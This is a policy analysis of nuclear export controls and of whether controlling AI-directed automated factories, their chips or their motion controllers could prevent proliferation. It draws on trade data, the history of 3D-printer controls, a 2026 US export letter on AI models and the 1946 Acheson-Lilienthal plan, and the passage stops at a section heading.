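# Controlling automated factories to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons

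## Nuclear controls today and what automated factories would change

Nuclear non-proliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states or to terrorist groups. Its main tools are treaties, inspections of nuclear sites and trade controls. Most of these tools concern fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, which every nuclear weapon needs. Trade controls also cover the specialized machines that help produce this material or make other parts of a weapon. If artificial intelligence (AI) ran factories that could make almost any machine on request, trade controls might weaken, because a buyer refused by every supplier could have the machine made instead. One proposed answer is to control the factories, but no state or international body operates such a regime. Anyone designing or judging one therefore has to start from the existing system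 that it would supplement or replace.

### Why fissile material is the main barrier

A weapon design is easy to copy, but fissile material has to be made in a large plant. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a weapon programme has to raise that share many times over in an enrichment plant. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a reactor has to breed it in uranium fuel. A second plant then has to separate it from the spent fuel, which is intensely radioactive.

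The first nuclear weapon programme showed that the main difficulty was producing the material. The United States spent more than four-fifths of its wartime bomb budget on the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced enriched uranium and plutonium, and about 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. In the 1960s, in what it called the Nth Country Experiment, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with no weapons background to design a bomb from unclassified literature. They produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. To build a working weapon, they would still have needed further engineering, which has taken real programmes years, and enriched uranium or plutonium, which they could not have got from reading.

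Inspectors can also count nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, bases its safeguards on this. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each state declares what it holds and where. Inspectors compare the declaration with plant records, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. They have no power to physically stop a diversion, so they aim to detect it early enough for other states to respond.

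### The two control lists

Safeguards work best on material that a state has declared. A government that wants a weapon may try to build a plant in secret. Export controls are meant to stop it from getting the equipment it would need.

The main rules come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of 48 states that voluntarily coordinate their export controls, according to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a guide from VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification. The group agrees on lists of what to control, but it has no inspectors and issues no licences. Each supplier state (a state whose companies make the controlled equipment) writes the lists into its own law. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025), for example, uses a code letter to mark each entry taken from one of the group's two lists.

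The first of these covers nuclear items proper, such as reactors, reactor components and centrifuge parts. It is called the trigger list because the mere presence of these goods requires safeguards, as Lindsey explains in *Printed Proliferation* (2016), a paper from an internship at a US national laboratory. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), a supplier may authorise such an export only after the recipient's government has formally ruled out any use leading to a nuclear explosive device.

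The second list matters more for factories. It covers dual-use goods, which ordinary industry needs but which could also contribute significantly to a weapon or to nuclear plants outside safeguards. *Guidelines Part 2*, a short public summary from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, gives six categories: industrial equipment, materials, uranium separation equipment, heavy-water plant equipment, test and measurement equipment, and components for explosive devices. Machine tools and robots count as industrial equipment.

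The full rules are in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023). An official who receives an application considers, among other things, whether the recipient state belongs to the NPT or a similar treaty and accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, whether the goods suit the stated use and the use suits the buyer, and whether the buyer has a record of clandestine procurement. Before approving the export, the supplier state should obtain a statement of what the goods are for and where they will be located. It should also obtain an assurance that neither the goods nor "any replica thereof" will serve a nuclear explosive activity or an unsafeguarded nuclear plant. If the goods are going to a country that does not follow the guidelines, the supplier should obtain a further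 assurance that neither the goods nor any replicas will be passed on to a third country without its consent. The guidelines therefore cover copies that a customer might make of a machine, but they rely on these assurances to control them.

Because no list is complete, the guidelines add a catch-all control. National law should also require a licence for an unlisted item if someone intends or may intend to use it in connection with a nuclear explosive activity. According to *The Challenge of Emerging Technologies to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Brockmann and Kelley, 2018), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the rule may apply when the exporter or the national authorities know that an item may go into a weapons programme. Catch-all controls are therefore very broad in law, but in practice they depend on somebody noticing that an order looks wrong.

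### One entry on the list: the milling machine

A milling machine cuts metal with a rotating tool. Workshops all over the world use milling machines to make moulds, engine parts and surgical implants. Most of these machines need no nuclear export licence, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls cover only the more capable ones. A milling machine that can be computer-controlled is covered if it meets any one of three tests: it positions its tool to better than 6 micrometres along a straight axis (a human hair is roughly ten times as thick), it has two or more rotary axes that can follow a contour, or it can coordinate five or more axes at once. Some machines are exempt, such as those that can make only gears or crankshafts. Japan, home to several large machine-tool builders, sets the same three thresholds in the 2021 version of the Ministry of International Trade and Industry's *Ministerial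 Order Specifying Goods and Technologies* (1991).

A builder can establish the accuracy of a whole machine model by selecting five machines, measuring each axis by an international test standard, and averaging the results. If the national authority accepts the average, that figure applies to every machine of the model. If an uncontrolled model's figure is close to the control threshold, the builder should reaffirm it every eighteen months.

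All this assumes a certain kind of industry. A manufacturer builds models in series and issues technical specifications, which are the entry's basis for judging what a machine can do. The machine must also cross a border, because the guidelines cover transfers but not what a country makes for itself. Above all, capable machines must be distinguishable from ordinary ones, rare enough for an official to look at each sale, and made by so few firms that a buyer they all refuse has no good alternative. The guidelines do not state this last assumption, but refusing sales would achieve little without it.

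The same logic applies to robots. The Nuclear Suppliers Group defines a robot as a multifunctional, user-programmable mechanism that moves parts or tools through three-dimensional space. This is close to the international standard definition of an industrial robot, which the International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) gives as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". But the group controls only two kinds, robots for handling high explosives and robots that withstand heavy radiation. An ordinary assembly robot needs no nuclear licence because it does not by itself bring anyone closer to a nuclear weapon.

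The rules already cover some whole factories. A general note extends the controls to unlisted items, expressly including plants, if listed components are their principal element and someone could feasibly remove those components or put them to other uses. A company that exports a plant consisting mainly of listed machine tools may therefore need a licence. The note does not cover a plant that contains no listed machines but could later produce them. Only the catch-all control could apply to such a plant, and it requires some sign of a weapons purpose at the time of sale.

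### What counts as a general-purpose automated factory

A general-purpose automated factory is a set of AI-directed machines that can make a wide range of products, including machinery, with little or no human labour. It resembles three more familiar things, but differs from them in ways that affect what a regime would have to control.

A 3D printer builds an object in layers from a digital file. Brockmann and Kelley describe a worry that also applies to factories, which is that one machine can turn files into potentially any physical object, and authorities can hardly detect the files when they are sent by email. But a printer is more limited in the materials it can use than in the shapes it can make. As Lindsey points out, a printer for plastic filament cannot use steel powder. Printing is also slow for large runs. In 2016 Lindsey put the resolution of sophisticated printers at somewhat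 under 100 micrometres. Resolution is not the same measure as positioning accuracy, and printers have improved since, but the figure gives a rough idea of how much less precise they are than a listed milling machine. A printer also usually makes a part rather than a finished product, so someone still has to finish the part, join it to others and test the result.

Some plants, called lights-out factories, run for long stretches without staff. The Japanese company FANUC has had robots building robots in this way since the early 2000s. But these plants make a narrow range of products, and engineers have worked out every step in advance. People have to do new engineering work before a plant can make a different product.

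A general-purpose factory may or may not be able to copy itself. The useful measure of this ability is closure, the share of its own parts and machines that a factory system can make. According to Lindsey, the open-source project RepRap produced a 3D printer in 2008 that could make most of its own components. Its builders still had to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the machine by hand, and it was not a general-purpose factory. Conversely, a factory might make thousands of kinds of machine and still depend on outside suppliers for its computer chips. High closure matters mainly because it would let the number of factories grow quickly, though estimates of how quickly vary widely.

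### How near such factories are in late 2026

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before and over twice as many as seven years earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics, a trade association. They installed more than 600,000 robots that year, and the federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. China accounted for 354,000 of the 2025 installations, or 59%, and Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of the robots installed there. Controls on automated factories that excluded China would not cover most new robots.

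Most industrial robots repeat a programmed task at a fixed place in a line, so their number is a poor measure of how general the lines are. Humanoid robots are more relevant because their makers intend them for workplaces laid out for people and for a changing mix of tasks. It is unclear how many exist, as published counts differ by a factor of two. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, an article for the state-run China Economic Net, reports an industry body's claim that China shipped over 40,000 in the first half of 2026, or 97% of the world total, but notes that the body did not disclose its method. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 worldwide for the same six months, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* (2026). Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot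 rolls off production line* gives a third firm's figures of 8,400 units and a 44% market share for the largest supplier, which imply a world total of about 19,000. Company filings are more reliable. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, reported building 5,716 humanoids in 2025 and selling 5,215.

Production of humanoid robots appears to be growing. China expects to produce more than 100,000 this year, Global Times reports. Tesla has begun series production of its Optimus robot in California, according to *Del prototipo a la fábrica* (2026), an account of the company's quarterly report in the Argentine newspaper La Opinión. According to the same article, this year's units will stay inside the company for testing and data collection, and Elon Musk named reliability as a central obstacle.

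So far, the robots do modest work in factories. Teams of UBTECH's Walker S humanoids have moved, sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial production lines, 廖 reports. Robots from the US company Figure worked for eleven months in a BMW plant in South Carolina and took part in more than 30,000 production cycles, according to La Opinión. At the Shanghai industry fair in September, exhibitors showed robots that insert optical modules with millimetre-level precision, and a system that installs memory cards is already at work in a Shanghai factory, City News Service reports. Unitree's founder expects commercial services to adopt robots sooner than industry will. Shanghai wants 8,000 humanoids on production lines by 2028, along with 600 industrial robots for every 10,000 workers, which would still leave about seventeen workers for each industrial robot.

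None of this amounts to a general-purpose automated factory. Such a plant would have to take the drawings of an unfamiliar machine, choose the materials, make and treat the parts, assemble them, test the result and correct its own errors. The machines now on sale handle, insert and inspect parts on lines that people have planned. The gap could still narrow faster than the robot counts suggest, because what is missing is largely the engineering needed to switch from one product to the next. The president of ABB Robotics, who has a commercial interest in the claim, told City News Service that how fast robots learn will soon matter more than how well people can program them. If he is right, switching a line to a new product will become cheap, and the cost of switching is much of what separates a lights-out factory from a general-purpose one.

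### The argument for moving control to the factories

Written out, the argument has six steps:

1. A weapon needs fissile material, and producing that material takes specialized equipment.
2. Export controls slow weapon programmes by keeping such equipment, and the machine tools behind it, out of their hands.
3. General-purpose automated factories will exist, and many parties will have access to them.
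4. Those factories will be able to make the specialized equipment, including machines that now appear on control lists.
5. A party with such a factory will have less need of listed imports, so item lists will restrain it less.
6. Control over the factories can do the work that the lists no longer do.

Steps 1 and 2 describe the present. Step 1 is about as well established as anything in the subject. Step 2 is clearly how the system is meant to work, although how much delay the controls have caused is a harder historical question.

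Steps 3 and 4 are separate projections. General-purpose factories could become common and still fall short of the best machine tools for a long time, since a factory can make good pumps and gearboxes without being able to hold tolerances of a few micrometres. Similar claims about 3D printing give reason for caution. Brockmann and Kelley concluded in 2018 that discussion of its nuclear uses mostly overestimated what the technology could do and who could get it. They found it too immature to help with the core of a weapon, and useful in centrifuges only for some components and ancillary equipment. Their findings do not apply directly to automated factories, because they are eight years old and cover one family of processes, whereas a factory could combine printing with cutting, heat treatment and precise measurement. Brockmann and Kelley also observed that automation in general lowers the knowledge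 a producer needs, and that printers worsen a problem that other production machines already pose. On this view, an automated factory would continue an old trend, though how far and how fast is uncertain.

Step 5 mostly follows if steps 3 and 4 hold, because licensing officers don't review machines that never cross a border. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's definition of "technology" includes blueprints and technical data for listed items, so a design from abroad would still need a licence unless it was already public. But an AI system that worked out the design locally would import nothing. The promise about replicas has a similar limit, since it binds only a party that has bought an original. The word "less" in this step is accurate because the uranium still has to come from somewhere, and the IAEA's accounting for it does not depend on who built the machines.

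Step 6 is a proposal. It does not follow from the other five, because the weakening of one control is no evidence that another is available. Factory controls would work only if the factory, or something it cannot run without, were a chokepoint, a step that every route to a weapon must pass through and that few enough parties hold for them to be able to refuse access. Today's dual-use list is based on roughly this assumption about precise milling machines. A factory that can make almost any machine would undermine the lists, but it could also make many of the machines that go into another factory, and any design for factory controls has to address this.

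## Finding a scarce layer to control, and judging how long it stays scarce

An automated factory consists of layers that its owner buys from different suppliers. AI models direct the work, and specialised chips run the models. Motion controllers, the electronics that turn a program into coordinated movement, drive the machine tools and robots. Those machines contain precision components such as bearings, gears and position sensors. The factory also needs feedstock (metal, plastic or other raw material) and design files that describe the product. A regime would need to control only one of these layers if that layer were a chokepoint.

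### A test for choosing the layer

The debate on AI regulation already has a method for making this choice. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares the inputs to AI development on four properties to find which input governments could control most easily.

- Detectability: an outsider can find the thing. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips in a large building with heavy cooling and a large power supply. An estimate they cite put the number of data centres of this size at only about 140 in 2023.
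- Excludability: whoever holds the thing can keep others from using it. A chip sits in one place and does one job at a time, whereas anyone who has a file can copy it at almost no cost.
- Quantifiability: a regulator can measure it. Chips can be counted, and their speed has a standard unit, operations per second.
- Supply-chain concentration: few firms make it. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors.

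Computing power rated high on all four properties, while data, algorithms and skilled people rated high on none. A trained AI model rated high only on concentration, because few organisations can produce a leading one.

The four properties show how easily a government could control something, but not whether controlling it would stop anyone. Sastry and colleagues argue separately that leading AI models need large amounts of computing power. A factory regime needs the same kind of argument for whichever layer is controlled.

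The table applies the test to a factory. The ratings for AI chips and trained models come from Sastry and colleagues. The rest are judgements by analogy, based on the trade figures and export-control history discussed below.

| Layer | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained AI models | Low | Medium | Low | High | Nobody can recall a published model |
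| AI chips | High | High | High | High | A finished model may need few of them |
| Motion controllers | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium, higher at the top end | Ordinary machines contain them too |
| Precision components | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium, higher at the top end | Distributors sell them in bulk |
| Machine tools | Medium | Medium | High | Low, higher at the top end | Many countries build them |
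| Robots | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | China makes its own in large numbers |
| Feedstock | Low | Low | High | Low | Most products use common metals |
| Design files | Low | Low | Low | Low | Copying is nearly free |

The high rating for chips applies to the big clusters that train leading models. Running a finished model takes much less computing power. Sastry and colleagues write that a single copy needs so little that finding the computers it runs on would be extremely difficult, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any regime. If a general-purpose factory needed a data centre to work out each new product, its owner would depend on a visible supply that a government could cut off. The owner would not depend on that supply if a finished model and a cabinet of chips were enough. Nobody knows yet which case is closer to the truth, and the argument for controlling factories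 through chips depends heavily on it.

The accuracy of machine tools is easy to measure, but many firms build them. Fewer firms make the best controllers and components. However, these parts are small, and once a machine builder has installed them, nobody outside the workshop can easily tell where they are.

Design files are the least suitable layer to control. According to Sastry and colleagues, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down its files for a printable handgun. By then people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times, according to *The Truth About 3-D Printing and Nuclear Proliferation* (Nelson, 2015).

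### Which countries a regime would need

Trade figures show which supplier states matter most for each layer. The machine-tool figures below come from the German Machine Tool Builders' Association (VDW, 2026), with export shares as reported by the trade site All About Industries. The robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR).

| Country | Share of machine-tool production, 2025 | Share of machine-tool exports, 2025 | Industrial robots installed, 2025 |
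|---|---|---|---|
| China | 37% | 21.6% | 354,000 |
| Germany | 12% | 16.7% | under 25,000 |
| Japan | 10% | 14.2% | 36,219 |
| United States | 9% | not given | almost 38,500 |
| Italy | 7% | not given | about 7,800 |

A control regime for machine tools that left out China would leave out the largest producer, exporter and user. China builds about as many machine tools by value as Germany, Japan, the United States and Italy combined. In 2025 it overtook Germany as the largest exporter for the first time, as its exports grew by 13% to €8.6 billion and Germany's fell by 10% to €7 billion. A buyer refused by the other four countries could therefore get most ordinary machines from Chinese firms.

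Such a regime might still restrict China itself, but only slightly. VDW puts Chinese production at about 30 billion euro and Chinese purchases at 25.2 billion. Together with the export figure, this implies imports of roughly 4 billion euro, or about 15% of what China buys. Those imports probably include many of the machines that Chinese builders find hardest to match. Seisanzai Japan reports that Japanese machine-tool exports to China rose by 19.9% in 2025 to 246.2 billion yen, so Chinese factories evidently still want foreign machines. Figures by value don't show how much those factories depend on foreign machines, because the totals combine cheap lathes with machines precise enough to need a nuclear export licence.

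Chinese firms are further ahead in robots. They installed 195,000 in China in 2025, nearly a third of all industrial robots installed worldwide. Their share of the Chinese market nonetheless slipped from 57% to 55% that year, because foreign suppliers' installations grew by 27% and theirs by 15%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). That share varies widely by industry. In 2024 it was 31% in car making and 90% in the metal and machinery industry (IFR, 2025). The metal and machinery industry matters most here because it makes machines. Its robot installations rose by another 44% in 2025, and a foreign embargo on robots would hardly affect it.

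Which countries a control regime needs depends on the layer it controls. A regime for chips needs Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States, and one for robots or ordinary machine tools would not achieve much without China. A regime for high-end machine-tool controllers needs both Japan and Germany, although neither is essential when judged by production volume. FANUC and Mitsubishi Electric in Japan and Siemens and Heidenhain in Germany have long been leading makers of these controllers, so if only one of the two countries joined, a refused buyer would still have an excellent supplier in the other. Public market shares for individual firms are scarce, partly because the makers report controllers as part of larger business lines.

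### What happened with 3D printers

Governments have already tried to control one general-purpose fabricator, the 3D printer. In 2015 the political scientists Matthew Kroenig and Tristan Volpe warned that 3D printing could help states build nuclear weapons. Nelson agreed that it was changing proliferation but thought the nuclear alarm was premature. She pointed out that printed guns were already in circulation, while printed parts for nuclear use would still need a lot of skilled finishing. Export controls also already covered a critical steel in both powder and solid form. But she supported controls on printers that fuse metal powder, and she thought the deeper problem was that sensitive technology increasingly takes the form of files.

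The export-control groups had begun to consider the question before this exchange. One of their expert groups heard the first presentation on printing in 2010, Brockmann and Kelley report, and several proposals followed. In 2014 Australia asked the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinates export controls on missiles, to list machines that print certain materials to a high density in a controlled atmosphere. The members declined. By 2018 most commercial metal printers had a controlled atmosphere and exceeded the proposed density, so the rule would have required licences for a large volume of ordinary trade. In 2016 France proposed that the Nuclear Suppliers Group list certain metal printers with a build chamber longer than 20 centimetres. Other members objected that this threshold would soon be out of date, and the proposal failed.

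These proposals failed for a reason that also applies to factories. More accurate milling machines are more useful to a weapon programme, so an accuracy threshold can separate the sensitive machines from the rest. Brockmann and Kelley could find no such measure for printers. Printers that make aircraft parts are much like printers that make dental implants, apart from their size and, to some degree, their precision. Similarly, measures such as floor area, power use and number of robots would not separate a general-purpose factory that can make sensitive equipment from one that makes dishwashers. A regulator would need to measure the range of things a factory can make, and there is no standard unit for that.

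Many entries on export control lists cover production equipment only if it is "specially designed" for a controlled product. Brockmann (2021) points out in *Additive Manufacturing for Missiles and Other Uncrewed Delivery Systems* that machines that serve many purposes fall outside such clauses. A general-purpose factory would be an extreme case, because the more products it can make, the harder it would be to describe it as specially designed for any of them.

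Most specialists thought waiting was reasonable. In April 2018, Volpe co-chaired a workshop in Berlin for technical experts, companies and officials. According to the organisers' summary, the Stanley Foundation's *Additive Manufacturing and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2018), the current nuclear risk from printing appeared low, and for most governments the costs of new controls probably still outweighed that risk. One participant said that developing a single new printed metal part can take years of research. The summary describes existing rules, including catch-all controls, as a workable stopgap, although participants wanted more analysis of how well catch-all controls work. Brockmann and Kelley found no public record of a government using a catch-all control to stop a printer sale.

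Three years later the missile regime had not agreed on any new list entry for printers, although its members had discussed the subject since at least 2013. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department added certain metal printers to its national control list without waiting for the regimes to agree. The rule covers machines that melt metal with a laser, electron beam or electric arc in a controlled atmosphere, monitor the work in progress and automatically correct the process. Australia's proposal ten years earlier had included the controlled atmosphere, but that criterion alone would still have covered ordinary machines. Adding automatic correction narrows the category. The rule also exempts exports to certain countries that have adopted equivalent controls, which encourages allies to follow.

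*Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment* (Grand-Clément and Reinertsen, 2026), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, is the latest broad assessment, though it concerns conventional arms, not nuclear weapons. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen reviewed the literature and interviewed 13 experts. They found that armed forces and arms makers mainly print parts, and that quality varies from machine to machine. Advanced work still needs skilled people, and printers can technically do much more than anyone uses them for. The European Union's control list normally follows the international ones, but it is now broader than the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 42-state group for conventional arms and dual-use goods, because of what they call "political roadblocks" in the group. They suggest that future rules use risk profiles, which would match the strictness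 of control to the product, the user and the circumstances instead of regulating every printer alike.

This history offers only weak evidence that governments were too slow. The forecasts of nuclear danger had not come true by 2018, and the one early proposal whose effects Brockmann and Kelley could check would have burdened ordinary trade. The slow pace did little visible harm because the skilled work of finishing and testing parts remained a barrier. AI-directed factories are meant to remove that barrier, and if they succeeded, a similar delay could do much more harm.

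### A control on an AI model

The AI layer has a more recent precedent. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two of its most advanced AI models, Fable and Mythos. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring them to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm calls the step unprecedented.

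Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, reports that Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers, while leaving older ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 available. The company said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. It described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers began to get Fable 5 back the next day.

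Although the episode did not involve factories or nuclear weapons, it shows how a control at this layer can work. A government sent Anthropic one letter, and access stopped worldwide. Anthropic could exclude users at once because it ran the models on systems it controlled. If an automated factory depended on a model hosted by the model's developer, a government could in principle cut the factory off from the model just as quickly. By comparison, a new entry on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list can take several years to get from proposal to national law, according to the Stanley Foundation.

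The control was also blunt. The letter concerned foreign persons, but American customers lost access too, presumably because a mass-market service cannot quickly check every user's nationality. Mayer Brown reports that Commerce authorised release to specific trusted partners, which resembles ordinary licensing. But a factory operator who could lose an essential service overnight for reasons unrelated to the factory would have a strong motive to find a substitute. The letter had no force over developers elsewhere, and it could not have recalled a model whose files were already public. Eighteen days are too few to show whether customers would have moved to other suppliers, or whether the control prevented any harm.

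### How long the scarcity would last

Machine tools show how a concentrated layer can spread. China led the world in production long before it overtook Germany in exports, and its government now wants to reduce its remaining dependence on imports. VDW reports that the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 classifies machine tools as a critical core technology. The plan also puts robotics at the centre of the country's industrial system, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Export controls strengthen the case for such programmes, because every refused sale gives local firms a guaranteed customer. Sastry and colleagues list this reaction among the limits of controlling computing power.

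Advanced chips should stay scarce for longer because ASML's most advanced lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and production is hard to expand quickly. But Sastry and colleagues note that some experts think other equipment could make high-end chips, though much less efficiently. A commercial chip maker would care about that loss of efficiency much more than a government that needed only enough chips to run one factory. High-end controllers and precision components fall in between. They are difficult to make well, but nothing suggests that a newcomer would need decades, and they would stay scarce for even less time if a factory could produce its own.

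Falling costs limit how long the AI layer stays scarce. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, and better chips make that computing power cheaper. Suppose that training a model able to run a general-purpose factory costs an amount C when the first developer succeeds, that a rival can spend B, and that the cost falls by a factor f each year. The rival can then afford it after log(C/B) ÷ log(f) years. If C is 1 billion dollars and B is 10 million, the wait is about 6.6 years if the cost halves each year, 4.2 years if it falls to a third, and 2 years if it falls to a tenth. These numbers are only illustrative. Because the wait grows with the logarithm of C/B, even a very large cost advantage adds little delay. If costs fall to a third each year, doubling the initial cost delays the rival by less than eight additional months.

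The wait could end much sooner if a developer published a capable model. Several American and Chinese companies release capable open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If one of these models were good enough to direct a factory, the rival would not need to train its own. Stealing such a model would have a similar effect for the thief. Control at the AI layer therefore lasts only until one capable developer declines to cooperate and releases its model, whatever licences the others need.

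The longer governments take to agree on a control, the less time it has to work before the layer stops being scarce. If a layer stays scarce for six years and the members of an export-control group need four to list it, the listing is useful for only two. Brockmann notes that the missile regime decides by consensus, and Grand-Clément and Reinertsen report that disagreement among participating states has blocked list changes in the Wassenaar Arrangement too. The 14 years between the first expert presentation on printing and the US control of 2024 would be too long for a regime covering automated factories.

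Governments can shorten the delay. The Stanley Foundation reports interest in preparing list entries in advance, so that members can adopt them quickly if a danger appears. A small group of supplier states can also act without the others, as the United States did with metal printers, but this works only if the group controls the supply of that layer. A few governments could act this way on advanced chips and perhaps on high-end controllers.

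On present evidence, a designer should start by controlling the chips used for large-scale AI, add the best motion controllers if both Japan and Germany agree, and leave ordinary robots, feedstock and design files uncontrolled. How long this would work is a guess, but a few years to a decade seems more plausible than several decades, and it would be closer to a few years if trained AI models turn out to need little computing power to run. The regime should therefore publish a yearly estimate of how much of the controlled layer a refused buyer could obtain from suppliers outside the regime. Once those suppliers can meet the demand, licences mainly burden the members' own firms, and the regime should drop the control or move it to another layer.

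## Deciding who may own the factories

States that control the supply of advanced chips or motion controllers can influence who builds an automated factory, so they have to decide whom to supply. Four arrangements are possible, each with a rough precedent in the nuclear industry, where governments have argued since 1946 over who should own the plants that can make fissile material.

| Arrangement | How it would work | How it could fail | Nearest nuclear precedent |
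|---|---|---|---|
| A few licensed companies | Governments license a handful of firms and can withdraw a licence | A firm leaks its technology, or its home government takes it over | Urenco, a European enrichment company |
| State ownership | Each government runs its own factories | Nobody outside can restrain the owner | Most plants that separate plutonium |
| An international authority | One body owns every factory of the dangerous kind, wherever it stands | Rival states never agree to create it, or a host state seizes a factory | The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946, which no one carried out |
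| Technology kept by the maker | The maker sells products or sealed machines, but never the knowledge of how to build them | Somebody steals the knowledge, or refused customers develop their own | Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, and sealed centrifuges |

The first two arrangements may hardly differ for a foreign customer, because a company needs its government's permission to export. Anthropic's shutdown of two AI models in June 2026 showed how fast a government can cut off users everywhere with one letter. The difference matters more to the owner's fellow citizens. A private owner and the government can check each other, since the owner can sue and the government can break up the company. If the state owns the factories, nobody inside the country can check it in the same way.

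### The 1946 plan for international ownership

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how the world could control atomic energy. The committee passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its best-known scientist. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded that an international body should own everything in the field that could lead to a bomb.

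The consultants first tried to design a system of inspection, but gave up on it as the main safeguard, partly for practical reasons. A single uranium enrichment plant of the wartime type would have needed an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have had to check people as well as accounts. Able engineers would not want such dreary work. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and could not look for a factory whose working principle they had never heard of. But the main reason was political. If states may run plants that can make bomb material and merely promise not to misuse them, each will suspect the others, and that suspicion gives each a motive to cheat.

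The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, its enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. It would also carry out all research on atomic explosives, so that no state could surprise it. Countries and companies could continue, under licence, activities that the consultants considered safe, such as medical tracers and small research reactors. An activity counted as dangerous if, as it stood or after subtle alterations, it solved one of the three main problems of making a weapon: obtaining the raw material, turning it into fissile material, and making the weapon itself.

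Ownership by the Authority would have made violations much easier to recognise. Under the plan, Barnard and colleagues wrote, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". An inspector who found a uranium mine that the Authority did not run would not have had to work out what the uranium was for. A factory regime could use the same rule. If a factory was itself illegal, nobody would need to prove that it had made parts for an enrichment plant.

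The rule would be harder to apply to factories, because the 1946 plan relied on controlling uranium, which is scarce. Barnard and colleagues remarked that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Factories use iron and other materials that every country has. The nearest equivalent to uranium is whichever factory input is still scarce, and which input that is may change within a few years.

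The definition of "dangerous" would also cover too much. Almost any general-purpose factory could make sensitive equipment after a change of program, which hardly counts as an alteration. The consultants expected their Authority to generate about half of all atomic power as a by-product, but a factory authority using the same definition might own most of manufacturing. An authority with a narrower definition could own only the factories that can make precise machine tools or other factories, and leave plants with a fixed range of products under national control.

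Any such line would need frequent revision, as the consultants warned about their own. They had classed some reactors as safe because the fuel would be "denatured", meaning mixed with a substance that made it unsuitable for bombs. The report came out on 28 March 1946. According to a State Department press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), public questions about denaturing had by 9 April led General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, to convene a group of the project's scientists to assess how much safety denaturing gave.

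### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The consultants left the order of the steps largely open. In a covering letter, Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority began work. The United States would therefore keep its bombs for some time while other countries handed over their mines. The committee also estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a capable country's five-year weapons programme by as much as a year.

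Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added that the Authority's members should be able to punish a violator, with no great power able to veto the penalty. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones before controls began. The United States would not give up its bombs until controls were in place, and the Soviet Union would not open its territory while only the United States had bombs. The Soviet Union later vetoed the plan in the Security Council, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949.

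Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any version of the plan, since his weapons programme was already under way. The failure therefore can't be blamed on the veto clause or the timetable alone. It shows how hard it is to agree on international ownership once one state leads and another expects to catch up, because the leading state has to accept limits while it is ahead and the others have to believe that it will.

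Barnard and colleagues also wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles so that, if the arrangement collapsed, no state would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own territory. This precaution would be weaker for automated factories because they have few engineers, whereas a government that seizes an enrichment plant loses the foreign engineers who ran it. If the factories could also build more factories, even an equal division when the arrangement collapsed would not stay equal for long.

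### Shared ownership in practice

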